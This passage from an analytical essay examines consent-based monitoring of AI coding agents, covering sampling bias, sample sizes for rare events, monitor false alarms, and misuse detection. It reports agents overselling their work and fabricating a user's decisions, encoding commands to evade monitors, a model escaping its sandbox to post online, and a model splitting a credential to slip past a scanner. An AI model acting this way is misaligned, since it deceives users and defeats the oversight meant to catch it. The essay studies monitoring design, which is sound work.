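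A biased sample may be good enough for tracking a trend. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that ρ does not show whether a survey is suitable for this purpose. In the invented example, if misbehaviour doubled in both groups, the opt-in measure would correctly double from 1.75% to 3.5%. But the measure can mislead when the mix of participants changes. If the less careful users began to share 8% of their sessions instead of 4%, the measured rate would rise to 2.09% even though the agent had not changed.

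Changes in who contributes to SWE-chat make its trends hard to interpret. Between April and September 2026, the share of agents' code that ended up in commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Over the same period, the number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. The agents may have improved, or the new contributors may have used different agents for easier work. Following the same developers over time would help to distinguish between these explanations.

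### Weighting by known traits

The usual remedy for an unrepresentative sample is weighting, or counting people from under-represented groups more heavily. In the example, careful users shared a fifth of their sessions and the others shared one in 25, so each shared session should count five times if it came from a careful user and 25 times otherwise. The weighted rate is then exactly 2.5%. Weighting adds some random error, because 30,000 of the sessions now carry three quarters of the weight. The 80,000 sessions give an estimate about as precise as 50,000 equally weighted ones would.

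Weighting works here because the example specifies which users are careful. A real provider knows only a customer's country, plan and perhaps programming language. Suppose it weights by country, and in every country careful users account for a quarter of sessions and are five times as likely as others to opt in. The measured rate is then 1.75% in every country, so weighting the countries differently doesn't change the overall measured rate.

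Chen, Hartmann and West (2022) state in *Differentially Private Propensity Scores for Bias Correction* that the correction works only if the known traits account for the whole connection between people's data and their decision to take part. Their example is a browser maker that measures use of private browsing. People who refuse to share usage data probably care more about privacy and use that mode more, so the company would underestimate how often people use it. Adjusting for country or age would help only as far as those traits predict concern about privacy.

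Non-response bias can remain in election polls even after careful adjustment. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examined a survey of 60,000 Americans matched to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. The survey still under-represented Trump voters in 2024, with ρ at −0.0030 after adjusting for turnout, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. Before the turnout adjustment, the 4,222 respondents in Texas were about as informative as 19 randomly sampled people.

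Chooi then took ρ from 2016 and subtracted the error it implied from the estimates for the later election. This reduced the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because ρ was similar in both elections. A provider could use the same method only if it had once learned the true rate of misbehaviour, for instance from a random audit, and only while its users and its consent default stayed much the same.

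The effective sample size that statisticians usually report for weighted results can also be falsely reassuring. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that it reflects the unevenness of the weights but ignores any remaining selection bias. A provider that weighted by country could report an effective sample size of tens of thousands when its data was only as informative as 430 random sessions.

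Weighting works least well when people decide whether to share after seeing what the agent did. Claude Code's request to share a transcript appears at the end of a session, so the answer can depend on how the session went. If users shared half of their ordinary sessions but only a quarter of those with misbehaviour, a true rate of 2.5% would be measured as 1.3%. Weighting by type of user can't correct this, because the sessions a person shares differ from the ones the same person doesn't. Angry users might instead share their worst sessions more readily, which would make the measured rate too high.

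Chen and colleagues propose weighting participants' data to match the data of people who refused full sharing. The provider sorts participants' data into types and sends the sorting program to refusers' machines. Each machine sends back one type, chosen with enough randomness to reveal little about the user. At a typical privacy setting, completely changing a user's data would change the probability of any type being sent by a factor of at most 2.7. The provider uses the results to estimate how common each type is among refusers, then sets the weights to match.

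For agents, the types might be short bug fixes and long unattended runs. The method would correct for refusers doing more unattended runs, but not for agents misbehaving more often in refusers' unattended runs than in participants', because it assumes that data of the same type is alike in both groups. It also has no data on people who refuse to send even one value, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

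### Checking the logs against a survey

A provider could also ask a random sample of users, including those who refuse monitoring, how often their agent has acted against their instructions. If those who refuse monitoring reported much more misbehaviour than those who allow it, the provider would have reason to suspect that its logs understate the overall rate. But people who refuse monitoring may also ignore surveys, and those who answer can report only the misbehaviour they noticed.

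Surveys can be inaccurate even on simpler questions, such as Covid vaccination status, which most people know. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a vaccination benchmark. In 29 of them the difference was too large to be chance, and the median error was 9.8 percentage points. Good design reduces the error but can still leave a large one. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a weighted survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a designed survey of about 2,700.

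Meng offers a way to decide which source to trust more. If a survey approaches 1% of a population and 60% of them answer, records covering 80% of the population are more accurate than the survey unless their ρ is about 26 times as large. That threshold falls to about 13 times if the records cover half the population, and to under 4 times at the 8% coverage of the opt-in example. A survey is therefore a more useful check on opt-in data than on opt-out data with few refusals. But when the two sources disagree, the provider still has to judge which is wrong, and the people who answered the survey may differ in unrecorded ways from those who didn't.

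### When privacy-sensitive firms leave together

The opt-out figures in the example look good partly because the people who refuse are individuals spread across all kinds of users. In practice, a legal department or an administrator may decide for thousands of developers. Banks and hospitals face similar rules and may get similar advice, so many could opt out after the same change in a provider's terms.

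Suppose such firms account for 10% of a million sessions and their agents misbehave in 6% of them, perhaps because the agents work on old systems under strict instructions. The rate elsewhere is 2.5%, so the true overall rate is 2.85%. If all these firms opt out, the provider measures 2.5% from the remaining 900,000 sessions, an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 2,300. Coverage is 90%, not much below the 94.5% in the earlier example, where the estimate was as accurate as one from a random sample of 300,000. If tighter permissions made agents in these firms safer than average, the provider would overestimate the rate instead.

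Something similar happens with websites that refuse to let AI companies collect their pages. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) shows that a refusal attributed to a site's owner may be a setting chosen by the company that supplies the site's software. Sites that refuse a crawler, a program that copies web pages, are also missing from every dataset built with it, so researchers who measure refusal from such datasets tend to underestimate it. A provider of coding tools could make the same mistakes by studying opt-outs only in the logs it still receives, or by counting one administrator's decision as thousands of separate ones.

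Weighting can't correct the measured rate if every hospital opts out of monitoring, because there are no hospital sessions left to weight. If a few hospitals stay, the provider can give their sessions more weight, but they may be the ones with the least sensitive work. Readers couldn't see these problems from an overall rate unless the provider also published the share of organisations and sessions it monitors in each industry.

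## How much data it takes to find rare agent misbehaviour

Even a sample with no consent bias can be too small to contain the misbehaviour the provider is looking for. The sample size needed depends on how often agents misbehave, and in 2026 independent researchers and OpenAI both published evidence of that rate from real use.

### Severe cases in 8,600 coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the AI research lab Transluce, covers 8,600 sessions, some from the opt-in SWE-chat dataset and some from Transluce's own use of coding agents. The researchers looked for two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it makes its work look better to the user than the transcript supports, for instance by claiming that tests pass when it never ran them. It evades monitoring when it weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission,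 for instance by skipping a required review.

A language model, Claude Opus 5, used a rubric to judge whether the behaviour was present in each transcript and whether it was severe. Behaviour counted as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code reaching production. Another model drafted the rubrics, and the researchers edited them. The researchers then tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read the cases marked severe, compared the results with a small hand-labelled set, and revised the rubrics. After several rounds, they had a third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the best case against each severe finding and decide whether to overturn it.

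In one severe case of overselling, the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned 16 blank answers. The agent made up the user's decisions and saved them in a file, where other agents would treat them as settled.

| Sessions | Behaviour | Number judged | Any instance | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
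| Transluce's own | Monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce's own | Overselling | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The severe rates for the SWE-chat sessions are probably too low, because the rubric treats anything the transcript can't prove as not severe. But the study doesn't report how often the judge was wrong in either direction. The gap between the two groups of sessions is also hard to interpret, because an agent can only evade a check that exists, so developers who set up more checks will tend to record more evasion.

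The study also gives rates by model, but these come from small samples. Claude Haiku 4.5 oversold in 62.2% of its 37 SWE-chat sessions and Claude Opus 4.7 in 17.4% of its 46. Developers also choose different models for different jobs, so the gap could reflect the tasks as much as the model. More sessions would reduce the random error but wouldn't correct for differences in tasks. Transluce says a fair comparison would require giving each model the same tasks.

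*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat, but counts a failure only if the developer visibly corrects the agent or objects. It therefore misses failures that the developer quietly fixes by hand, and cases where the agent oversells its work and the developer believes it. Its rates and Transluce's measure different things.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

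In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The system covers 99.9% of this traffic, and most of the rest comes from unusual or local setups. The main monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, is given the whole session, and the more serious cases reach a human reviewer within 30 minutes. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* puts the volume at tens of millions of interactions.

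OpenAI found agents encoding commands to get them past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. After an automated script asked for the time hundreds of times, one agent started replying with instructions to delete files, apparently aimed at whatever was sending the messages. OpenAI found no sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

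The monitor flagged every case that employees had independently reported, and some they had not. Comparing it with employee reports is a fairly weak test, since employees report only what they notice. A monitor might also share the blind spots of the agents it watches, which is one reason OpenAI uses several models, including older ones, to check each session.

OpenAI can monitor nearly everything here because it is both the employer and the provider. With outside customers, coverage depends on consent, and rare events take much longer to find when coverage is low.

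### How many sessions it takes to see one event

Suppose an agent misbehaves in a share *p* of sessions, independently of one another. The probability that *n* sessions contain no misbehaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, that probability has to fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

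The same calculation run backwards gives the "rule of three": if *n* sessions contain no events, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n. Drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero means little unless we know how thoroughly anyone looked. A monitor that catches half of the cases needs twice as many sessions to support the same limit.

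If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 sessions and the agent handles a million sessions a week, about ten cases occur each week. The provider needs to monitor 300,000 sessions to be 95% sure of seeing one. That takes ten weeks if 3% of sessions are monitored, as they might be under opt-in, and under three days if 90% are.

Coverage also affects what the provider can conclude when it sees no events. After a week without an event at 3% coverage, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000, or almost 100 cases in the 970,000 unmonitored sessions. At 90% coverage the upper limit is 1 in 300,000, or about a third of a case in the remaining 100,000 sessions. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about crime reports. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, that is better evidence that there were none than the same report from 10%. These estimates assume that the unmonitored sessions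 resemble the monitored ones, which may not be true if users who consent differ from those who don't.

One case may not be enough to recognise a new kind of failure. When Williams, Sheahan and colleagues searched ChatGPT conversations for new misbehaviour in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. To meet that standard, the sample must contain about 20 cases of each type on average, so the number of conversations needed rises from 3/p to about 20/p, where p is the behaviour's rate per conversation. With roughly 700,000 conversations, they could expect to find behaviours that occurred at least once in 35,000.

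Measuring a rate takes still more data. The random error in a count of *k* events is about √k, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 events. For the behaviour in the example, that means about 9.6 million monitored sessions.

| Goal, for a behaviour in 1 of 100,000 sessions | Sessions needed | At 3% coverage | At 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of at least one event | 300,000 | 10 weeks | Under 3 days |
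| Williams and colleagues' standard for a new behaviour | 2 million | 67 weeks | 16 days |
| Rate to within 20% | 9.6 million | About 6 years | 11 weeks |

Some failures are so rare that even nearly complete coverage of a large sample will probably miss them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A run of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it, so OpenAI relies on adversarial testing for such cases.

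### False alarms

The figures so far are for a monitor that never raises a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, then at 90% coverage it raises about 900 false alarms a week. Even if it also catches all nine real events in those sessions, only about one alert in 100 is real. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, the provider needs six full-time reviewers.

Lower coverage doesn't improve this ratio. At 3% coverage, there are 30 false alarms a week and one real event about every three weeks. Reviewers have less to do, but each alert is still about 99% likely to be false, and they might stop taking alerts seriously long before the first real one. A provider that counted alerts without checking them would overestimate the rate of real events about a hundredfold.

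Test sets contain far more bad sessions than real use does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common misuse is, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence of how a monitor will perform in deployment. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms only up to a point. If 0.1% of harmless sessions get the monitor's highest possible score, no threshold that flags anything can bring the false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

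A monitor can do well in testing and still produce many false alarms in real use. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks more than 10,000 agent sessions a day at the taxi company Uber. In tests, it raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.2%, or about 115 a day at Uber's volume. In real use, 49% of the alerts that reached analysts were false, another 17% came from harmless activity such as authorised security tests, and 34% were real problems.

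That is far better than one in 100, mainly because the most common problem at Uber, employees' agents exposing passwords and other credentials, isn't especially rare. Even so, the credential alerts became too numerous for staff to review by hand.

A second, more careful check can remove many false alarms, but it can also dismiss real events. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a two-stage check that reviews Claude Code's actions before they are carried out. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. If a second stage had the same effect on the 909 weekly alerts in the example, it would leave about 42 false alarms and eight real events.

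The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases of agents going beyond what users had authorised, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Because such cases are rare, it is hard to find enough of them to test a monitor precisely.

False-alarm rates also depend on whether they are measured per action or per session. Anthropic's 0.4% is per tool call. If errors were independent, a session with 100 calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. A low rate per call can therefore still mean frequent interruptions in long sessions.

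### Why clustered events take more data

The 3/p formula assumes that sessions are independent, but misbehaviour often clusters. In Transluce's study, one SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion, and nobody else had more than six. This user had written detailed rules for code review, which gave the agents more rules to break. If this developer had never installed the logging tool, over two fifths of the severe cases would have been missing from the data.

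Statisticians allow for clustering by multiplying the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)c, where *m* is the number of sessions per user and *c* is the correlation between sessions of the same user. With 20 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The rate estimate that took 11 weeks at 90% coverage would then take about 31 weeks.

Clustering is a bigger problem when users decide whether to be monitored, because each refusal removes all of a user's sessions. Suppose the million weekly sessions come from 50,000 users with 20 each. The behaviour affects only one user in 2,000, perhaps because of an unusual setup, and occurs in 2% of that user's sessions. It still occurs in one session in 100,000, but all of the cases come from 25 people. If a random 3% of users opt in, there is a 47% chance that none of the 25 is among them, and the provider then won't find the behaviour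 however long it waits. A random 3% of all users' sessions would eventually include some of the cases.

The formula also works for users instead of sessions. If one in 2,000 users is affected, the provider needs 3 ÷ (1/2,000) = 6,000 users, about 12% of the total, to take part for a 95% chance of including at least one affected user.

Failures can also cluster by task. If an agent deletes data only during database migrations, a million web design sessions won't reveal the problem. Detection depends on how many migrations the monitoring covers, and developers may be especially reluctant to share those.

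A provider may have to start collecting data again when it releases a new model version. At 3% coverage, a provider that replaces its model every two months will usually retire each version before completing the ten-week search. Pooling data across versions helps only if the versions fail in similar ways. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. A few weeks of data may therefore poorly predict how even the same model will behave over the next few weeks.

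### What an opt-in sample can and can't do

The data a provider needs depends on whether it wants to discover that a behaviour exists, estimate its rate, or stop each instance before it does harm.

Opt-in works best for discovering misbehaviour, because a single well-documented case proves that a behaviour is possible, even if the people who shared their sessions are untypical. Transluce found its severe cases in opt-in data, and a behaviour that occurs in 2% of sessions would turn up within the first few hundred. OpenAI also discovered misbehaviour through a limited group of users. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the barrier meant to keep it off the public internet, and used that weakness to post its results on GitHub.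 Existing tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

Providers can also search consented data more efficiently. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, drawing only on data from users whose settings allowed it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. This reduces the reading needed, but it can't find a failure that never happened to anyone who shared their data. Opt-in can also be too slow for an event as rare as one in 100,000, since the agent may go on doing harm for the ten weeks it takes to find the first case.

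An opt-in sample is often large enough to estimate the rate of a common behaviour. At a rate of 2%, an estimate within 20% needs 96 events, or about 4,800 sessions, which 3% coverage supplies in little more than a day. It is harder to tell whether the people who opted in are typical.

OpenAI was able to test whether public chat data can predict how often models misbehave in real use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had newer models rewrite the last reply in each conversation, then compared how often the models misbehaved with estimates from OpenAI's private data. The predictions were within about a factor of three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That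 is precise enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to show whether a new model has made a failure 50% more frequent.

Prediction errors for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or about finished work, were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations, and its age and format may explain these errors more than opt-in itself does. The private data used for comparison is also incomplete. Williams and colleagues included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and excluded business customers, the API and Codex. Nobody has yet published a similar test of opt-in data against a full record of coding sessions.

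Stopping every instance of misbehaviour requires a check in every session where harm could occur. If 3% of users opt in and misbehaviour is equally common among everyone else, even a perfect monitor can stop at most 3% of cases. The monitor also has to act before the harm occurs. Uber's system collected its data hourly, and credentials had often left the company by the time it raised an alert. Uber therefore added a simple check that can block a prompt before it is sent. Of the 212 credentials this check flagged, 206 were real.

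Anthropic's check in Claude Code also runs before the agent acts. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When it blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach, so a false alarm leads to a retry rather than taking up a reviewer's time. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the check would be on by default for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anthropic found that the check did at least as well as users who approved actions by hand, though it had earlier reported that those users accepted 93% of requests.

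A check of this kind doesn't need to pool data from many users or keep a session after it ends, so a provider could run it everywhere while asking permission to retain content. It does need to follow the whole session. In OpenAI's internal trial, a scanner blocked the long-running model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces, neither of which would have set off the scanner, and reassembled it later. OpenAI's replacement monitor reads the full sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

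## Why consent works differently for detecting misuse

A developer whose agent deletes a database usually wants somebody to find out why. A person using an agent to break into a company wants nobody to find out. The case against voluntary monitoring for misuse starts from this difference:

1. A misuser gains from being unobserved.
2. Refusing monitoring is cheap.
3. Misusers therefore refuse more often than other users.
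4. Voluntary monitoring therefore misses many of the people it exists to find.

### A million accounts and a hundred misusers

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to misusers, and a monitor that catches half of the misusers it covers. If nobody can opt out, it catches 50. If users can opt out, and 3% of ordinary users and 80% of misusers do, the monitor still covers 97% of accounts but only 20 of the misusers, so it catches 10.

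These figures are invented, and nobody has published the share of misusers who opt out. The result depends heavily on it:

| Misusers who opt out | Misusers caught | Misusers among opted-out accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 48 or 49 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 20% | 40 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 50% | 25 | 1 in 600 |
| 80% | 10 | 1 in 376 |
| 95% | 2 or 3 | 1 in 317 |

Coverage is about 97% in every row, so a provider can learn very little from high coverage about how well an opt-out scheme catches misusers. The provider would also underestimate how common misuse is. If 80% of misusers opt out, even a perfect monitor would find only one misuser in about 48,500 monitored accounts, when the true rate is one in 10,000. Weighting can sometimes correct the estimated rate, but the provider still can't catch a misuser whose sessions it never saw.

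Opt-in monitoring does worse than opt-out at detecting misuse. If 3% of ordinary users and 1% of 100 misusers turned monitoring on, it would cover one misuser and have a 50% chance of catching that person.

### Who would actually refuse

The clearest evidence that people who misuse AI value being unobserved comes from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. It describes a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Some of the virologists were working on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. According to Anthropic, the platform used a zero data retention service "to hide content". This is one case, and the motive is Anthropic's inference. Many honest companies buy the same service to protect their clients' confidentiality, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm.

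Being caught is also a smaller setback for a misuser when accounts are easy to replace. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days.

How easy it is to refuse depends on who grants the refusal. A switch in a settings menu takes one click. On OpenAI's API, a customer needs approval and must accept additional requirements, which should deter anyone using a false identity. But the provider vets the company that signs the agreement, and that company may have thousands of users. After the bans, the virology platform's users kept using Claude through partners that had zero data retention.

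Some people who misuse agents are careless and probably never open a settings page. One suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters ran a large operation to collect stolen credentials, yet exposed a server's address and the access tokens for several messaging bots. An Iranian operator openly asked Claude for malicious software, and Claude refused nine out of ten such requests. An opt-out default would keep people like these under monitoring, while an opt-in default would leave them out, along with ordinary users who ignore the setting.

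Careless misusers are probably less dangerous than careful ones. Anthropic treats open malicious intent as a sign that someone isn't very sophisticated. Published cases can't show how common careless misusers are, because such people are easier to catch and so are likely to be overrepresented.

When a thief uses someone else's account, the owner's choice about monitoring applies. A hacktivist in the September report attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys. Suppose half of the 100 misusers use stolen accounts, which have opted out at the usual 3% rate, and the other half opt out at the 80% rate. The monitor then catches about 29 misusers instead of 10.

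The owners of those accounts would almost certainly want monitoring if asked after the theft. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that stolen credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A bank that refuses monitoring in order to protect its clients therefore also gives up a way to detect the theft of its own credentials. This is a good argument for monitoring by default, but a weaker one for making it mandatory, since potential victims have strong reasons to agree once they understand the risk.

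The argument that misusers will refuse monitoring is strongest for competent people who misuse their own accounts. For careless misusers and account thieves, the default setting matters more than the right to refuse.

### Opting out as a warning sign

If misusers opt out more often than other customers, a provider might treat opting out as evidence of misuse. In the example, 80% of misusers and 3% of other customers opt out, so opting out multiplies the odds that an account belongs to a misuser by about 27. But only 80 of the 30,077 opted-out accounts belong to misusers, and the other 99.7% belong to honest customers. A provider that banned every opted-out account would lose about 375 honest customers for each misuser it removed.

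Checking the accounts individually wouldn't work well either. At 15 minutes each, 30,077 accounts would take one reviewer about four working years. The reviewer would also have little to read, since these users have refused the monitoring that would supply content.

Opting out could still strengthen other evidence of misuse. Suppose some pattern in billing or connection data fits half of all misusers and one in 1,000 ordinary users. Across the million accounts, it would flag 50 misusers and 1,000 ordinary users, so fewer than 5% of the alerts would be right. Among the opted-out accounts, it would flag 40 misusers and 30 ordinary users, so 57% of the alerts would be right.

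That improvement depends on the pattern being equally common among honest people whether or not they opt out. People who turn off monitoring for privacy are probably more likely to use a VPN or an anonymous email address. If the pattern fitted one in 100 honest people who had opted out, the provider would flag 300 of them along with the 40 misusers, and only 12% of the alerts would be correct.

Opting out would probably also become a weaker sign of misuse once misusers learned that providers treated it as one. Some would leave monitoring on, which would help the monitor, but honest users who opted out would still face extra checks, making their right to refuse worth less. At most, the arithmetic supports using opt-outs to decide which already suspicious accounts to examine first, and a provider that does this should tell users before they choose.

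### Evidence spread across requests and accounts

A monitor could check each request as it arrives and then discard it, which would give people who care about privacy less reason to refuse consent. This detects misuse when a single request is plainly harmful, but often no single request is.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in another conversation, about remote access and which security tools can spot it. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest an attack.

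Evidence of misuse can add up across requests. As a rough example, suppose misusers are twice as likely as ordinary users to make a certain kind of request. If one user in 10,000 is a misuser, one such request raises the chance to about one in 5,000, which is far too low to act on. Fourteen of them multiply the odds by 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, so the user is more likely than not a misuser. A monitor that keeps no record of earlier requests starts from one in 10,000 each time. Real requests in one project are related, so the evidence would build up more slowly than this.

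Anthropic's cases also involve misuse that is hard to see in a single exchange. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to obtain goods for Russian government and defence customers. The work consisted of price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches that "seem individually mundane". In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks through more than 4,700 invented dating profiles. The instructions read like those for an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

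Sometimes a provider has to compare accounts to detect misuse. Illicit distillation, for example, is the unauthorised use of one model's answers to train another. Anthropic attributes its largest case to the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic looks for such networks partly through metadata, such as signs of irregular account activity, so a provider can sometimes connect accounts without using the content of their exchanges.

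Defences that assess a user's past requests together also need a way to link those requests to that user. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes a stable account or identifier for this purpose.

A provider could keep a running suspicion score for each account and delete the text, which would be enough for the fourteen requests in the calculation. But the score would reflect only what the classifier was checking for at the time, and without the text, the provider couldn't reassess the requests using better criteria.

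Retained transcripts can let a developer check for misuse after its monitoring has failed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's own report, describes one such error. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for outside firms that supply human feedback used models without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the system from recording flags. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges. Scores alone would have left Anthropic with nothing to check, but it had retained transcripts and could later run a different classifier over them. This flagged 62 transcripts outside authorised testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

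A monitor that reads requests together may still act too late. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, monitors were good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, but when a user had split up the task, they were poor at locating the point where harm began.

### What stored records have revealed

In the virology case, checking a single request was enough to start an investigation. A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and Anthropic's wider investigation then uncovered the platform behind it, which served dozens of life scientists.

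The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so investigators had to look through a lot of innocent work to find the few efforts with notable potential for harm. A provider can't run such a search on material it has already deleted.

Other cases began outside the company. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner and its partner INPACT led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Records can help confirm such a tip, but this one didn't come from them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists several sources of leads, including intelligence partners, public sources, and the company's own detection tools and enforcement team.

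None of these reports includes the number of cases the company would have missed without stored content. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but its published total isn't broken down by detection method. A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic chose those accounts because it had enough detail to assess them, so the analysis can't be used to estimate how often detail was lacking. The closest thing to a count is in the August risk report. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wrote there that it had caught several attacks through compromised accounts or keys only by looking across many requests.

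The cases also don't fully match the policy they support. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* justifies 30-day retention for the company's most capable models by pointing to espionage and extortion campaigns that can be detected only across many requests. But the September report contains no misuse of those models apart from one distillation case. The retention rule also changes nothing for customers whose content Anthropic already kept. The case for the rule therefore depends on how much misuse passes through accounts with zero data retention, where Anthropic has the least evidence. Because of that gap, the small number of published cases from such accounts is weak evidence that the problem is small.

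Providers could narrow the uncertainty without revealing their methods. A provider could run its single-request checks on each request in its closed cases and publish how many of those cases the checks would have caught without any history. The count would exclude misusers nobody caught, but it would show how much the stored history had contributed to the known cases.

### Moving to models nobody monitors

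A misuser can also switch to a model with downloadable weights and run it on their own computers, where no provider sees the requests and no consent rule applies.

The threat reports describe several partial moves of this kind. The virology platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. A researcher whom Anthropic links to Chinese military institutions ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was increasingly disrupting people who appeared to use several models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds the example of a Chinese influence operator. These people combined tools or got around refusals, but none of the cases shows someone leaving a provider because of monitoring alone.

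People who leave a monitored service to avoid detection lose capability as long as its models are better than the alternatives. The virology operator returned to Claude within days of the bans despite having a competitor's model available, which suggests that the alternatives weren't good enough for everything. In another case, a researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals used only Anthropic's weakest class of models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that these models gave the researcher mainly clerical help.

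Misusers lose less by switching to freely available models as those models improve. According to ai.rud.is, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 is as capable as Anthropic's invitation-only Mythos 5, but the site offers no measurements. Before releasing GLM 5.3, its maker Zhipu tried to copy cyber skills from leading American models. It gave up on Anthropic's Fable because of the safeguards and switched to models it thought had weaker ones. Catching this kind of copying could slow the improvement of the models misusers would switch to, but it can also push the copying onto another company, as it did here.

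Suppose mandatory monitoring drove 60 of the example's 100 misusers to other tools. The monitor would catch 20 of the 40 who stayed, still twice as many as under opt-out. The effect on public safety would depend on what the other 60 could do with their new tools, which the number of bans doesn't measure. The provider would also no longer see their activity or be able to warn their targets. This seriously limits what mandatory monitoring can achieve, but it doesn't rule out a benefit while misusers keep trying to get back in.

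### Security researchers who look like attackers

Monitoring may also deter people doing legitimate security work. A tester hired by a company to attack its network might well ask both questions in Houze's example. More context won't always clear the tester, because an authorised test can follow the same steps as a real attack, and the contract that permits it may never appear in the session.

Nobody has published how many researchers stay away for this reason. Some might also stay away to protect their own material, such as private test questions they don't want a provider to store. Others might be unsure what a provider would treat as an attack, and so what could get them banned.

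Some bans are mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the number of appeals. The figures don't show how many of these people were security researchers.

One response is to vet researchers in advance and give them wider access. Anthropic's classifiers failed to separate useful toxin research from dangerous work, and the company now argues that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Vetting suits university laboratories and established security firms, but a researcher working alone may have no institution to vouch for them. They would probably gain more from a published rule on permitted testing and a warning before any ban.

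## Telemetry disputes over developer tools

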